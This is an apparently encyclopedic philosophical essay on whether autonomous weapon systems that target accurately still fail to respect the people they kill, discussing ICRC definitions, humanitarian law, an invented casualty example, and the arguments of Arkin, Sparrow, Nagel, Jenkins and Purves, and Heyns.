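# Respect for persons and the human role in autonomous lethal targeting

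## Autonomous weapons, accurate targeting and respect for persons

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. People build it, decide to use it and switch it on, but nobody chooses the particular tank, radar or person it strikes. Governments, lawyers, engineers and philosophers have argued about such weapons since the early 2010s. Much of the argument has been about accuracy, for instance whether a machine can tell a man carrying a rifle from a man carrying a metal tube.

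Suppose an autonomous weapon can target accurately and only ever kills people whom the laws of war allow an army to kill. Whether it wrongs those people is still an open question. Respect for persons is the requirement to treat each human being as someone with moral standing, and not merely as a thing to be used or removed. Some philosophers and campaigners doubt that a killing can meet that requirement if no person chose the victim. Others think a lawful target has no further complaint about the method, and everyone else has good reason to prefer the more accurate weapon. The two sides disagree about whether a person must have a particular role in each decision to kill, and what that role would be.

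### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is the humanitarian body whose mandate includes promoting the laws of war. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes how an autonomous weapon system works. After a person activates it, its sensors measure properties such as heat, shape, speed, weight or sound, and the system compares the readings with a "target profile", a general description such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. When something matches, the weapon applies force. The ICRC adviser Neil Davison explains in *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* that the person who activates the weapon therefore does not know exactly whom or what it will strike, or exactly where or when.

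The ICRC's definition does not require artificial intelligence, so even a landmine counts as an AWS, though a crude one. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, places the mine at one end of a scale and a human being at the other, and finds the interesting cases in between. He also requires an autonomous weapon to be complex enough that, even when it works perfectly, some uncertainty remains about what it will attack and why. He means this to exclude automatic guns such as the Phalanx, which defends ships at close range. The ICRC counts such guns, which navies have used for decades, as autonomous weapons.

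A remotely piloted drone falls outside both definitions because a person chooses the target and fires. The drone may steer itself, but the ICRC does not count autonomy in navigation. The ICRC also excludes decision-support systems from its definition. These are software that proposes or ranks targets and leaves the decision to attack to a person.

Some weapons fall between these and are harder to place. The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, uses three categories that the US Department of Defense drew up in 2012. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a person has selected, such as an air-to-air missile that a pilot fires at a radar contact and that then guides itself. A human-supervised autonomous weapon selects its own targets while a person watches and can override it. A fully autonomous weapon selects its own targets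 and needs no supervision. Horowitz thinks Israel's Harpy arguably belongs in this last category because it circles until it detects a certain type of radar and then destroys it, whether the radar is on a military base or on the roof of a school.

According to the ICRC, militaries mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, usually where there are no civilians and almost always with a human supervisor who can intervene. The ICRC also sees these limits loosening as militaries invest in swarms and in loitering munitions for attack. Most of the moral argument is about autonomous weapons that target people, which, apart from mines, are not yet in normal use.

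### Whom an army may attack

*Jus in bello* is the set of rules on how a war is fought, as distinct from whether to fight it. These rules take legal form in international humanitarian law (IHL), which has three principles that govern attacks. Distinction allows attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. To spare civilians, the principle of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to check the target, choose the means with care, and call off the attack if the facts change.

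Applying a single rule, such as proportionality, can involve very different tasks. *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (Amanda Sharkey, 2019) reports Noel Sharkey's distinction between easy and hard proportionality problems. The easy problem is choosing the munition that would kill the fewest children in a nearby school, which software could conceivably do. The hard problem is deciding whether the military gain justifies any attack near the school.

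The law also protects combatants who are *hors de combat* (out of the fight) because they have surrendered, been captured, or been incapacitated by wounds or sickness. Nobody may attack them. Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Law of Non-International Armed Conflict*, protects such people even in a civil war.

Recognising a combatant is not enough, because his legal status can change within seconds while his uniform and rifle stay the same. The ICRC compares a soldier who lays down his weapon and raises his hands with one who is about to shoulder it and fire. The two movements may look alike in sensor readings. Sparrow describes an unconscious soldier, badly wounded and cut off from his comrades, who has had no chance to surrender and whom a computer could hardly tell from a man lying in ambush. Even a white flag is ambiguous, because some states read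 it as surrender and others as a wish to negotiate.

The same problem arises with civilians, who lose their protection for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities. Sharkey summarises the ICRC's three tests for this. The act must do enough harm to military operations, the harm must follow directly from it, and the person must have designed it to help one side against the other. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian stealing weapons from a military base, which would look the same on camera whatever his motive. He keeps his protection if he is stealing for personal gain, but soldiers may attack him during the theft if he means to help the enemy.

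Target discrimination means distinguishing the people and objects that an army may lawfully attack from those it may not. Accuracy should mean success at that whole task, not just at identifying fighters.

### An invented example

In an invented example, a valley holds 2,000 people, 100 of them combatants. A machine flags 95% of the combatants and wrongly flags 1% of the others. A human crew flags 90% of the combatants and wrongly flags 2% of the others. Each strikes everyone it flags.

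| | Combatants struck | Civilians struck | Civilians among those struck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 95 | 19 | 1 in 6 |
| Human crew | 90 | 38 | about 3 in 10 |

One in six of those struck is a civilian, which someone told only "95% detection, 1% false alarms" would probably not expect. This happens because civilians outnumber combatants nineteen to one, so the 1% error rate applies to many more people. If only 20 of the 2,000 were combatants, the same machine would strike 19 of them and about 20 civilians. An officer can infer very little from a weapon's test results until she knows who is in the area, and keeping the weapon away from civilians may do more good than improving its software.

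Replacing the crew with the machine halves the number of civilians struck. Someone who cares only about that number has enough reason to prefer the machine, provided that the rates hold in the field and the army has no third option. The machine also strikes five more combatants, which is a gain only if the army needed to kill them. It does not follow from these figures that the 19 mistaken killings are acceptable. The officer could predict roughly that number before she switched the machine on, but not who would be killed.

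With no false flags, the machine strikes 95 combatants and no civilians, so the complaint that it kills civilians by mistake no longer applies. But if four of the 95 had thrown down their rifles or lay unconscious, those four strikes were still unlawful. The argument therefore needs a stronger assumption, that the AWS never attacks anyone who may not lawfully be attacked. This might be called the perfect-discrimination case. If no bystander dies in the blast either, the machine kills 91 people, each of them a lawful target at the moment of the strike.

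The law permits those 91 killings but does not require them. Horowitz records the worry that a human soldier might spare a lawful target who seems about to surrender, while a robot would follow its order and kill him. In the valley, every permitted killing goes ahead. A better error rate could not show whether the 91 have any complaint about how they died.

### Whether it is enough to beat human soldiers

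The best-known argument for autonomous weapons comes from the roboticist Ronald Arkin. His 2010 article *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* gives six reasons why robots may come to observe the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when identification is doubtful. It may have better sensors than a human. Engineers can build it without fear or anger. It need not be prone to "scenario fulfillment", the tendency under stress to fit new information to existing beliefs, which Arkin links to the *USS Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. It can combine information from more sources, faster. A robot working alongside soldiers could also report their abuses, which might deter some of them.

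Arkin bases the human side of the comparison mainly on a 2006 report by the US Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines deployed in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants, which covered needlessly damaging property as well as hitting or kicking someone. 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines thought that troops owed noncombatants dignity and respect, and 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant.

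This is good evidence that soldiers fall short, but rather poor evidence of how they compare with machines. The answers cover attitudes and admitted misconduct. They do not give the rate at which soldiers mistake civilians for fighters, which the comparison needs, and Arkin had no field results for machines. He is open about making a forecast. *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013) describes his laboratory's work, including a prototype tested in simulation, as baby steps towards robots that comply with IHL at least as well as soldiers do. It lists recognizing people *hors de combat* among the profound problems still to solve. Arkin's baseline is that robots comply with IHL better than humans do, though not necessarily perfectly, and he thinks that if they reached it, there might even be a moral imperative to use them. In the meantime he supports a moratorium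 rather than a ban, and he insists that a human being must always bear responsibility for the weapon's use.

Part of Arkin's case also depends on which humans the machine replaces. A frightened infantryman may shoot first to save his life, but a drone pilot thousands of kilometres away has no such reason to. The philosopher Erich Riesen defends the development of AWS in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, on the Blog of the APA, but concedes that the argument that a machine is free to hold back and use nonlethal force applies equally to remotely controlled vehicles.

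Sparrow accepts that soldiers often behave badly in war, but he denies that machines should be judged against their record. If a soldier deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants, it is no defence that other soldiers kill three. Soldiers could always refrain from targeting noncombatants, so it is reasonable to demand full compliance even though they seldom achieve it. Sparrow argues that fielding a machine one expects to break the rules makes sense only to someone who considers nothing but the number of civilian casualties. He credits earlier versions of the point to Daniel Brunstetter and George Lucas.

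The reply has force, but it proves less than it may seem to. Sparrow's soldier kills deliberately or carelessly. A careful soldier who makes a reasonable mistake has done neither, and nobody demands that he never err. Much therefore depends on how to classify the 19 civilians in the valley. The officer who launches the machine does not aim at them, though she knows roughly how many there will be. An officer who sends in the crew has the same kind of knowledge, but expects 38. If foreseeing the errors makes it wrong to launch the machine, it is hard to see why sending the crew would not also be wrong, and the conclusion should be to send neither. Sparrow can still point to one real difference. Each member of the crew has a duty that he could have kept, whereas nobody can keep it on the machine's behalf once it is running.

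Civilians facing either 19 deaths or 38 would presumably choose the machine. Sparrow argues that an army which offers people a choice between two ways of endangering them has not obtained their consent in any sense that could justify endangering them. They have reason to prefer the smaller danger, but that reason adds nothing to the comparison of casualties.

Riesen sets a lower standard than Arkin. He thinks AWS need only match the average performance of systems with a human in the loop, because they would also spare a country's own soldiers death, trauma and guilt. He imagines an international body setting a tolerance level, perhaps a maximum share of noncombatants among the dead for a given type of attack. Under such a scheme, regulators would approve or reject the valley's one-in-six figure in advance. Someone who shares Sparrow's view of what soldiers owe to noncombatants will find that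 alarming, though engineers routinely reason about dangerous technology in this way.

All of this matters only while the machine makes mistakes. Sparrow grants that machines may distinguish military from civilian targets reliably, perhaps better than people can, in some settings, such as anti-submarine warfare or air-to-air combat. His deeper objection is that killing in war must preserve a relation of respect between persons, and he presents it as holding however reliable the machine is.

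### Objections that accuracy would answer

Sharkey sorts the objections to autonomous weapons into three groups: what the weapons can do, what they should do, and how they affect the likelihood of war. Better accuracy would remove most of the objections in the first group. A machine that treats a child forced to carry a rifle as a fighter, or that fails to notice a surrender, has a defect. Engineers may fix it, or commanders may keep the machine out of places where it fails.

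The objections about war and peace would still apply if autonomous weapons were perfectly accurate, and they might even be stronger. A government has fewer reasons to hold back from using force when it risks neither its own soldiers nor a scandal over dead civilians. This worry is serious, but it concerns everyone whom a future war might harm and gives the 91 people in the valley no special grievance. Riesen points out that it applies to any technology that makes fighting safer.

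Objections about responsibility are harder to classify. A responsibility gap exists when a machine causes a wrong for which no person can fairly be held responsible. In the perfect-discrimination case no strike hits a protected person, so there is no unlawful killing to answer for and no gap of that kind. Someone might still hold that a lawful killing also needs a person who can answer for it. The human rights lawyer Christof Heyns, as Sharkey reports him, objects that errors would remain with nobody to hold to account, which would not apply to a machine that made no errors. He also objects that targeting decisions without human deliberation are arbitrary, which no improvement in accuracy would change. Peter Asaro likewise rejects AWS even if they could satisfy IHL, since he thinks that taking a life requires an informed and considered human judgement. Objections of this kind, which would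 still stand in the perfect-discrimination case, are accuracy-independent.

A weapon that never errs in a crowded city may be too fanciful a case to test whether an objection depends on accuracy. Sharkey doubts that machines will ever satisfy the law, because she thinks they would first have to become moral agents with a real understanding of human behaviour. If she is right, a machine that never erred in a crowded city would be something like a person, and it would be much less clear what its decisions lacked. Open water or a plain with only tanks on it is a better test, because fairly ordinary software might come close to zero errors there if it could also recognise surrender and disablement. An objection that doesn't depend on accuracy should apply there too, so someone who objects to autonomous weapons only in cities is probably worried about accuracy.

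### What a person might have to do with a killing

People who press accuracy-independent objections agree that a human being is missing from the killing, but they differ over what she should have been doing. She might have to:

- cause the death, in the sense that her own act sets it in motion;
- control the weapon, by directing it, limiting it or being able to stop it;
- judge the killing, by considering this target and concluding that it is right to attack him;
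- answer for the killing, by explaining it and taking the blame or punishment if it was wrong;
- direct the killing at someone as a person, acting towards him for reasons that concern him.

Causing a death, controlling the weapon, judging the target, being accountable and respecting the person killed are different relations, and someone can have one without another. A soldier who lays a mine may cause a death years later without controlling or judging it. A sailor watching a close-in gun in automatic mode can stop it without having judged any of its targets. Commanders generally answer for war crimes that their units commit, including acts they never considered. When an American Patriot missile battery shot down allied aircraft in 2003, Horowitz notes, nobody was held personally accountable, although people had plainly helped to cause the deaths. An analyst could judge a target with great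 care while seeing him only as an obstacle. "Meaningful human control", the standard on which much of the diplomacy has centred, can cover several of these relations at once, depending on who defines it.

The officer who switches on the perfect machine in the valley causes 91 deaths. She can answer for them if she understood what the machine would do. She has some control because she chose the place and the hour, and she has more if she can call the machine back. She has not judged any of the 91 individually, because she did not know who they would be. Whether she has acted towards any of them as a person depends on whether such a general intention can count as directed at someone.

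## The argument that killing in war must be an act between persons

Sparrow takes the idea that killing in war must preserve a relation of respect from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's essay *War and Massacre* (1972). Nagel wrote it during the Vietnam War, when the American government was describing the deaths of women and children in air attacks on villages as a regrettable side effect of legitimate attacks on guerrillas. He wanted to explain why some ways of fighting are wrong even if they work. He was not thinking about machines that select targets, so whether his explanation covers them is a matter of interpretation.

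### Hostility as a relation between particular people

Nagel contrasts two kinds of moral reasoning. A utilitarian considers what will happen and chooses the lesser of two evils, while an absolutist considers what she would be doing to people and refuses to do certain things to them whatever the results. For instance, she will not kill prisoners to shorten a war, though she may try to shorten it in other ways. Her rule against murder forbids murdering one person even to prevent several other murders, because its purpose is not to minimize the total number of murders.

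Nagel explains these limits by observing that hostility is a personal relation. Anyone who treats another person with hostility must be able to justify it by something about that person. In one of his examples, a passenger arguing with a taxi driver about an excessive fare should not mock the driver's accent or flatten one of his tyres. In another, a candidate for office who learns that his opponent's wife is an alcoholic should not use this to blackmail him into withdrawing, even if the opponent's election would be a disaster. In both cases the attacker exploits a vulnerability that has nothing to do with the quarrel.

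Nagel admits that the general principle is difficult to state. He says roughly that anything a person deliberately does to someone else must be "aimed at him as a subject". A subject here is, roughly, someone with his own point of view who can understand what another person is doing to him. The act should express an attitude to him and not just to the situation, and he should be able to recognise that he is the object of that attitude. Without this, Nagel thinks, hostility becomes a bureaucratic operation in which the attacker may simply be taking the easiest path to a goal.

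Shooting someone can satisfy the principle. A soldier who fires a machine gun at a man throwing grenades at her is responding directly to the threat he presents. She could instead shoot his wife and children, who are standing nearby, to distract and capture him. That would be wrong even though he would survive, because nothing about his family justifies attacking them. Nagel regards the bombing of Hiroshima as the same act on a larger scale. The principle therefore protects civilians regardless of what attacking them would achieve.

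Nagel calls a person innocent if he is currently harmless, however wicked he may be. A hairdresser who supports his government's evil policies is therefore innocent, while a conscript driving a tank towards the enemy is not, however deeply he regrets it. Supporting personnel are harder to classify. Nagel asks whether they contribute to the army's arms and logistics or only to the soldiers' needs as human beings, so munitions workers seem to be part of the threat and farmers are not.

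This line doesn't quite match the legal one. Nagel's test seems to protect an army cook, whom the law generally lets an enemy attack as a member of the armed forces. It seems to expose a civilian munitions worker, whom the law protects as a person even though the factory may be a military objective. An AWS that attacked only lawful targets could therefore kill people whom Nagel would spare, and so could a soldier who obeyed the law. To keep the question about machines separate from this one, it is best to assume that everyone the machine kills is a legitimate target by both tests.

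Nagel also limits what soldiers may do to legitimate targets. He condemns dum-dum bullets, flamethrowers and napalm because they do far more to a man than stop him fighting, and so, he says, attack the men and not the soldiers. Medical personnel are protected for a similar reason, since they attend to needs that a wounded soldier has as a human being, and the enemy's conflict is not with his existence as one. Nagel finds these limits harder to explain than the protection of civilians, and allows that some may be arbitrary or conventional. Limits on the manner of attack matter most for autonomous weapons, because a weapon that selects only legitimate targets might still be a wrongful way to kill them.

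Nagel tries to deepen the account by asking what an attacker could say to her victim. A soldier with a bayonet could say "It's either you or me." Nobody could seriously tell the people of Hiroshima that they had to burn to give their government an incentive to surrender. A utilitarian might answer that he would tell them that, if he thought the reason sufficient. Nagel replies that this is a justification to the world at large. He suggests that treating someone horribly may require a justification that the attacker can offer to that person in particular. He calls the suggestion tentative and says it needs much more development.

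He also qualifies his defence of absolute limits. He thinks that in extreme cases someone may have no choice but to do something terrible, but that they still can't claim to have been justified.

### Sparrow's argument in steps

Sparrow applies this account to autonomous weapons. He does not number his steps, but they are roughly these:

1. Whatever a person intentionally does to someone, even in war, she must aim at him as a subject, out of an attitude to him.
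2. If she kills him, this requires her to acknowledge the facts about him that make him a legitimate target. In doing so she grants that he might have been a noncombatant, with a right against direct attack.
3. Only a moral agent can stand in this relation to another person.
4. An AWS is not a moral agent.
5. When an AWS attacks, no person decides whether the target should live or die.
6. So nobody stands in the required relation to the person who dies.
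7. So the attack fails to respect him.

None of these steps depends on the machine's error rate. If the argument is sound, a machine that kills only legitimate targets still wrongs each of them, and better sensors would not prevent this wrong.

Under step 2, distinction involves more than classifying people. A soldier who checks whether a man is a fighter treats him as someone who might have a claim on her. A machine that compares him with a target profile might classify him the same way without recognising any such claim.

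The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, which draws on Sparrow, adds in support of step 3 that if it is wrong to treat persons as mere means, it seems wrong to let a mere means decide how to treat them. But this argument uses "mere means" in two senses. Treating a person as a mere means is a way of disregarding him, whereas a machine is a mere means only in the sense that it is a tool. Traffic lights are also tools, and letting them determine when people may cross the road disrespects no one. If letting a machine determine who dies is different, the reason must be something about what killing requires.

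Step 1 is also more plausibly read as requiring only that the victim could recognise the attack as aimed at him if he knew the facts. A man whom a sniper shoots from behind never recognises anything, and neither do most victims of artillery. If Nagel's principle required actual recognition, it would forbid a great deal of ordinary warfare, and he clearly means it to allow some killing. But a combatant killed by an AWS may also meet the weaker requirement, because if he knew the facts, he could recognise himself as one of the fighters whom the officer set out to kill.

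Sparrow words step 5 cautiously. In the article he says that "in some fundamental sense" nobody decides. In an interview with Ethics & International Affairs, the journal that published the article, he says that in some sense the weapon system determines who should live or die. The two descriptions are compatible if the machine is not a person, but both leave out the officer who launched it.

### The machine as the officer's weapon

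Sparrow raises this difficulty himself. Unless machines become moral agents, it is odd to describe the robot as the one who kills. It seems at least as natural to call it a tool the officer uses to try to kill someone, though she does not know whom. The relation that matters would then be between her and the people who die, and step 5 would be false or at least misleading.

The officer does not know who her victims will be, and when she launches the machine this may not even be settled yet. Sparrow thinks that neither point decisively rules out such a relation, because both are also true of weapons already in use. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away probably has no idea who is there. A mine kills whoever triggers it, and nobody could have named that person when the soldier buried it. If the users of these weapons can stand in a relation of respect to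 those they kill, it is unclear why the user of an AWS could not.

The following comparison assumes the perfect-discrimination case for the AWS.

| Weapon | What the attacker knows about the victim | When his identity becomes fixed | What the weapon responds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle aimed at a visible man | She can see him | Before she fires | Nothing about him |
| Cruise missile fired at coordinates | Usually only what kind of place he is in | More or less at launch | Nothing about him |
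| Mine | Almost nothing | When he triggers it | Pressure or another trigger |
| Perfect AWS | That he will be a legitimate target | When the machine selects him | Signs that he is a legitimate target |

The officer with the autonomous weapon system knows less about her victim than the rifleman does, but in one respect she knows more than the soldier who lays a mine. Unlike a rifle or a mine, her weapon sorts people between the launch and the death. This sorting can be seen as a more refined way of aiming, or as the very decision that a person ought to have made.

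Parts of Nagel's essay favour the first view. He says that an attacker need not address her victim directly, and he treats weapons as instruments for expressing hostile relations. He thinks weapons of mass destruction fail as such instruments because they are indiscriminate, a fault that a perfect AWS would not have. He also says that hostile attitudes are directed at certain "real or presumed characteristics or activities" of the victim. Someone can hate or fear the men shelling her town without knowing who they are. So an attitude towards people identified only by a description, such as those fighting in the valley, may be personal enough.

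The law of distinction also gives this argument some support. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) quotes Article 48 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which places the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants on the parties to the conflict. On this wording, the weapon is something a party uses to keep or break its duty. That does not settle the moral question, since a party could keep its legal duty and still show no respect for the people it kills.

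Sparrow notices that comparing AWS with mines and missiles could lead someone to think worse of mines and missiles rather than better of AWS. Many people are already uneasy about anonymous killing at long range, perhaps especially with mines and improvised bombs. But that conclusion would go much further than an objection to autonomous weapons, because it would also condemn the officer who fires a missile at a barracks.

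### Whether a complex machine carries the officer's intention

Advocates of autonomous weapons praise their ability to make complex decisions without human input. Sparrow also suggests that the more of this ability a weapon has, the harder it is to believe that it connects the killer and the killed directly enough. Even if the machine is not a moral agent, it may have enough agency, or imitate it well enough, to interfere with what he calls the transmission of intention. He links this to the worry about responsibility gaps.

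This argument works only if the machine has a particular amount of agency. Nagel's limits apply to what people do to one another, not to every way in which someone dies. If nobody kills the man in the valley, his death is like a death in a landslide, and no killing has broken Nagel's rule. If somebody does kill him, the obvious candidate is the officer. The machine must therefore be enough of an agent that she is not the killer, but not so much of one that it could itself stand in the relation to the man that Nagel requires. Sparrow could say that she wrongs the man by leaving his death to such a process. But leaving him to it is something she does to him, so the question of her attitude to him returns.

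Animals have some agency without being moral agents. In an invented example, a guard sets a trained dog on an armed intruder. The dog perceives the man, chases him and chooses where to bite, yet the guard has plainly attacked him. Now suppose that she releases the dog into a dark wood to attack whoever is there. The dog is no more of an agent than before, but this seems much worse because she no longer has any reason that applies to the person it bites. If she knew that only armed intruders were in the wood, the second case would look much more like the first.

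This suggests that an intention can pass through an intermediary with some agency, provided that the intermediary picks out the people the intention is about. If so, accuracy matters to the relationship. The officer in the valley meant to kill fighters, and the imperfect machine carried out that intention in each of its 91 strikes on legitimate targets, but not when it struck 19 civilians. Sparrow presents the missing relationship as a problem that greater reliability would not solve. But if the machine is a tool, a more reliable one might bring the officer closer to the people she kills, or at least closer to killing only people she has a reason to kill.

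Sparrow could object that a machine may hit the right people without hitting them for the right reason. Suppose it identifies fighters by small regularities in how they move, which nobody can put into words. Every person it selects is a fighter, but the officer cannot say why it selected this one when it did. Sparrow's definition of an AWS includes this kind of uncertainty. However, the cue that reveals a target can differ from the reason for attacking him. A thermal sight finds a soldier by his heat, which is not the reason for shooting him. An opaque machine does make it harder for anyone to check that the reason applies before the target dies. But to require that check is to require judgement about each target, and that requirement needs its own defence, since an intention can be directed at someone without such judgement.

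Sparrow concedes much of this. He suspects that the argument about failed transmission depends on a richer idea of autonomy than the one he has assumed, and says that at least some weapons in early development probably have no agency at all. For those weapons, he argues instead from convention, based on what people take such killing to express.

### Jenkins and Purves on weapons already in use

In *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow*, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves (2016) take Sparrow to hold that autonomous weapons differ from accepted ones because they fail to transmit respect for enemy combatants or, worse, transmit disrespect. They call this distinction illusory and conclude that it cannot support a moral difference between autonomous weapons and existing methods of waging war.

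They also suggest that respect may permit an army to use an AWS. Suppose an army could permissibly send soldiers into some situation, but would expect to kill fewer civilians by sending an AWS. Sending the AWS would then be consistent with an intuitive understanding of respect. An officer who chooses the weapon that endangers fewer civilians seems to have taken those civilians seriously as people.

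Jenkins and Purves think machines will quite likely become better than soldiers at targeting. They cite AlphaGo and Watson, which beat leading human players at the board game Go and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and say it doesn't matter whether the machines understood what they were doing. Those victories are weak evidence about targeting, because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, whereas a man raising his hands may be surrendering or reaching for something. But their claim about respect is conditional, so it doesn't depend on the forecast.

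Jenkins and Purves also consider people on the attacker's own side. Sparrow argued that an army can demand that its soldiers spare civilians but cannot make moral demands of a machine. They reply that this may be a reason to prefer the machine. They cite Michael Robillard and Bradley Strawser, who argue that societies often exploit soldiers by passing moral responsibility for war to people in a vulnerable position. A machine cannot bear that responsibility, so replacing a soldier with one might spare him a wrong, though this leaves open whether anyone else would take it up.

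Sparrow objects on behalf of the combatants, so the argument about civilian casualties does not obviously answer him. An officer might use napalm on enemy soldiers because, in some unusual terrain, it was the weapon least likely to spread to a village. For Nagel this would still be an atrocity against the soldiers. A smaller danger to civilians justifies a weapon only if the weapon is already a tolerable way to treat its targets. Jenkins and Purves therefore need their comparison with missiles and mines to succeed before their point about civilians can do much to answer Sparrow.

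If it does succeed, the point about civilians seems strong even from the combatant's point of view. The officer could tell him that she had to stop him fighting and chose a weapon that would not hit the people behind him. She would still be attacking him because of what he is doing, and the villagers would affect only her choice of weapon. She would not be using him to get at some other target, as the bombers of Hiroshima used civilians.

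In *Robots as “Evil Means”?*, his rejoinder to them, Sparrow (2016) considers the idea that some weapons are *mala in se*, or evil in themselves. He thinks the category would be redundant if it rested on distinction and proportionality, because the existing rules already forbid indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks. A weapon that is usually indiscriminate can also sometimes be used in a way that spares civilians, as when an army fences off and marks a minefield around a base to keep them out. So a weapon that is evil in itself must be wrong for some other reason.

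In a note to the rejoinder, he accepts that only the most hardline deontologists, who hold that acts can be wrong regardless of their results, would refuse to do certain things however many lives were at stake. He suggests it is more precise to say that using such a weapon is a moral tragedy even if it saves lives. This is very close to Nagel's view of extreme cases. It also narrows the practical disagreement, because both sides could accept that an officer should sometimes launch the machine to save a village. They would still disagree about whether she had wronged the combatants.

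### The perfect machine in the valley

The case for a perfect machine is hard to resist when the human crew would kill 38 civilians. Comparing the machine with an equally perfect crew is more revealing. Both would kill the same 91 legitimate targets and nobody else. Jenkins and Purves's argument about civilians then gives no reason to prefer the machine, and if they are right about accepted weapons, the 91 have no reason to object to the machine. If Sparrow's strong argument is right, there is still a reason to send the crew.

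It is hard to say what one of these 91 could complain about. He might protest that the officer did not know he was there, but so could someone killed by a missile. He might also object that what examined and chose him was not a person, but a missile does not examine its victims at all, and it is hard to see why that would be more respectful. Unlike the missile, the perfect machine would at least have spared him if he had surrendered.

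The comparison comes out differently if the machine replaces a soldier or drone pilot who would have watched each man before firing. She could have recognised him as someone with a claim on her, whereas no one does so at the moment of attack when a machine is used. Jenkins and Purves's comparison may show that an AWS is no worse in this respect than a missile or a mine, but it would not follow that an AWS is as good as a rifle in the hands of a conscientious soldier. If respect comes in degrees, replacing riflemen with machines might reduce it even if replacing a minefield with them would not. Sparrow's strong argument requires a minimum level of respect that a missile strike meets and an AWS attack does not. Neither ignorance of the victim nor uncertainty about who he will be can establish such a minimum.

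The presence of a human being does not guarantee a relation between persons either. According to the essay in The Strategy Bridge, respect survives as long as a person makes the choice to kill, or acts on what decision-support software proposes. Nagel's principle is more demanding. Human beings carry out the kind of bureaucratic operation he describes, and a pilot who thinks only of clearing a list by the end of her shift may be engaged in one. Unlike the machine, she could have treated her target as a subject, but that ability does not mean she did. An officer who studies the valley for a week, launches the machine because of what the fighters there are doing, and stands ready to call it back might come closer to what Nagel had in mind.

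### From single weapons to whole operations

All these comparisons concern one officer who launches one weapon at a particular place. Sparrow later wrote *Robots and Respect Revisited: From Autonomous Weapon Systems to Autonomous Military Operations*. The change of scale in that title matters for the claim that the machine is only a tool, whether or not one accepts his original argument.

Suppose that software also decides which valleys to attack, in what order and with which machines, and that the only human order is to defeat the enemy's northern army. The officer who fires a cruise missile has a reason for hitting those coordinates, but in this larger operation nobody has a reason for attacking any particular place, only for fighting the army as a whole. The general who gave the order still intends the deaths of enemy fighters, and if the machines work perfectly, they will kill only enemy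 fighters.

If a general intention is enough in one valley, it may be hard to say why it would not be enough for an entire front. But a minister who declares war also has a general intention that enemy soldiers will die, and it would be strange to say that he has acted towards each of them as a subject. This matters less in an ordinary war, because his order passes through many people, some of whom can still respond to the particular men they fight. When a machine carries out every later step, the minister's intention is the only one. Anyone who defends the AWS as a mere tool must either accept that such an intention is enough or say how much an attacker has to know about whom she is fighting, where and why.

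## The argument that killing by machine treats people as objects

Sparrow's argument depends on a relation between an attacker and the person she kills. A more familiar objection is that every human being has dignity, and that letting a machine kill a person treats the victim as a thing. Human Rights Watch, the ICRC and some governments have made this objection, which covers enemy soldiers as well as civilians. If they are right, the 91 fighters whom the perfect machine kills in the valley have a complaint, whatever the officer who launched it intended.

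### What dignity means in this debate

Human dignity is the worth that people supposedly have as human beings. Immanuel Kant thought that things have a price but people have dignity, because people can govern their actions by moral principles. Nobody can lose this worth, so it is puzzling how anyone could violate it. Sharkey takes an example from Lennart Nordenfelt, who writes on dignity in health care. People say that concentration camp guards robbed prisoners of their dignity, but also that nobody can take a person's dignity away. The puzzle disappears if inherent worth is different from social standing and self-respect, which people can have more or less of.

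An AWS therefore cannot reduce anyone's inherent worth. The objection must be that its users fail to act as that worth requires. For Kantians, this usually means treating someone merely as a means. The bombers of Hiroshima used civilians in this way. A soldier who shoots a fighter usually doesn't use him, since she would be just as well off if he had stayed at home. The complaint on his behalf is that he is treated as an object in the way.

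Bernhard Koch, in Ethik und Militär's *Human Dignity and “Autonomous” Robotics*, gives as examples of humiliation the sexual photographs that guards took of prisoners at Abu Ghraib and the shaving of women's heads in France shortly after the Second World War. Losing one's hair is not normally degrading, so what counts as humiliation depends partly on convention.

| Sense of dignity | What is supposed to be wrong with an AWS | Whose dignity |
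|---|---|---|
| Inherent worth | It ends a life without any grasp of what the life is worth | The combatant killed, and the soldier who hands over a moral decision |
| Not being a mere means or object | It treats a person as a match for a target profile, or exposes him to danger for other people's ends | The combatant targeted, and the civilian put at risk |
| Not being humiliated | It leaves nobody to plead with, and people live in dread of it | The combatant targeted, and civilians living nearby |

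### From a target profile to an object

Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn gave an early version of the argument in *The Morality of Autonomous Robots* (2013). They accept that machines sometimes kill people by accident, but argue that programming a robot to kill a human treats a rational being "as if it were merely an object". The philosopher and Swiss diplomat Ariadna Pop (2018) quotes this passage on an ICRC blog. Johnson and Axinn think a machine cannot be moral and only follows its programmers' values. The legal scholar Petra Perišić reports in *Killed by Robot or Human* (2025) that they compare an armed robot to a mousetrap, which kills whatever has certain characteristics and behaves in a certain way. A mousetrap is mechanically closer to a mine than to the perfect AWS, because it doesn't check that it has caught a mouse.

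Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, argues that the rights to life and dignity forbid fully autonomous weapons even if they can obey the law. He calls killing by such a weapon "death by algorithm" and thinks it treats people like pests. Sharkey reports two further reasons: the target cannot appeal to his enemy's humanity, and the people in whose name the machine kills lose the chance to make a moral decision. Heyns bases his argument on the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, which links dignity to the right to life, though elsewhere he relies more on Kant.

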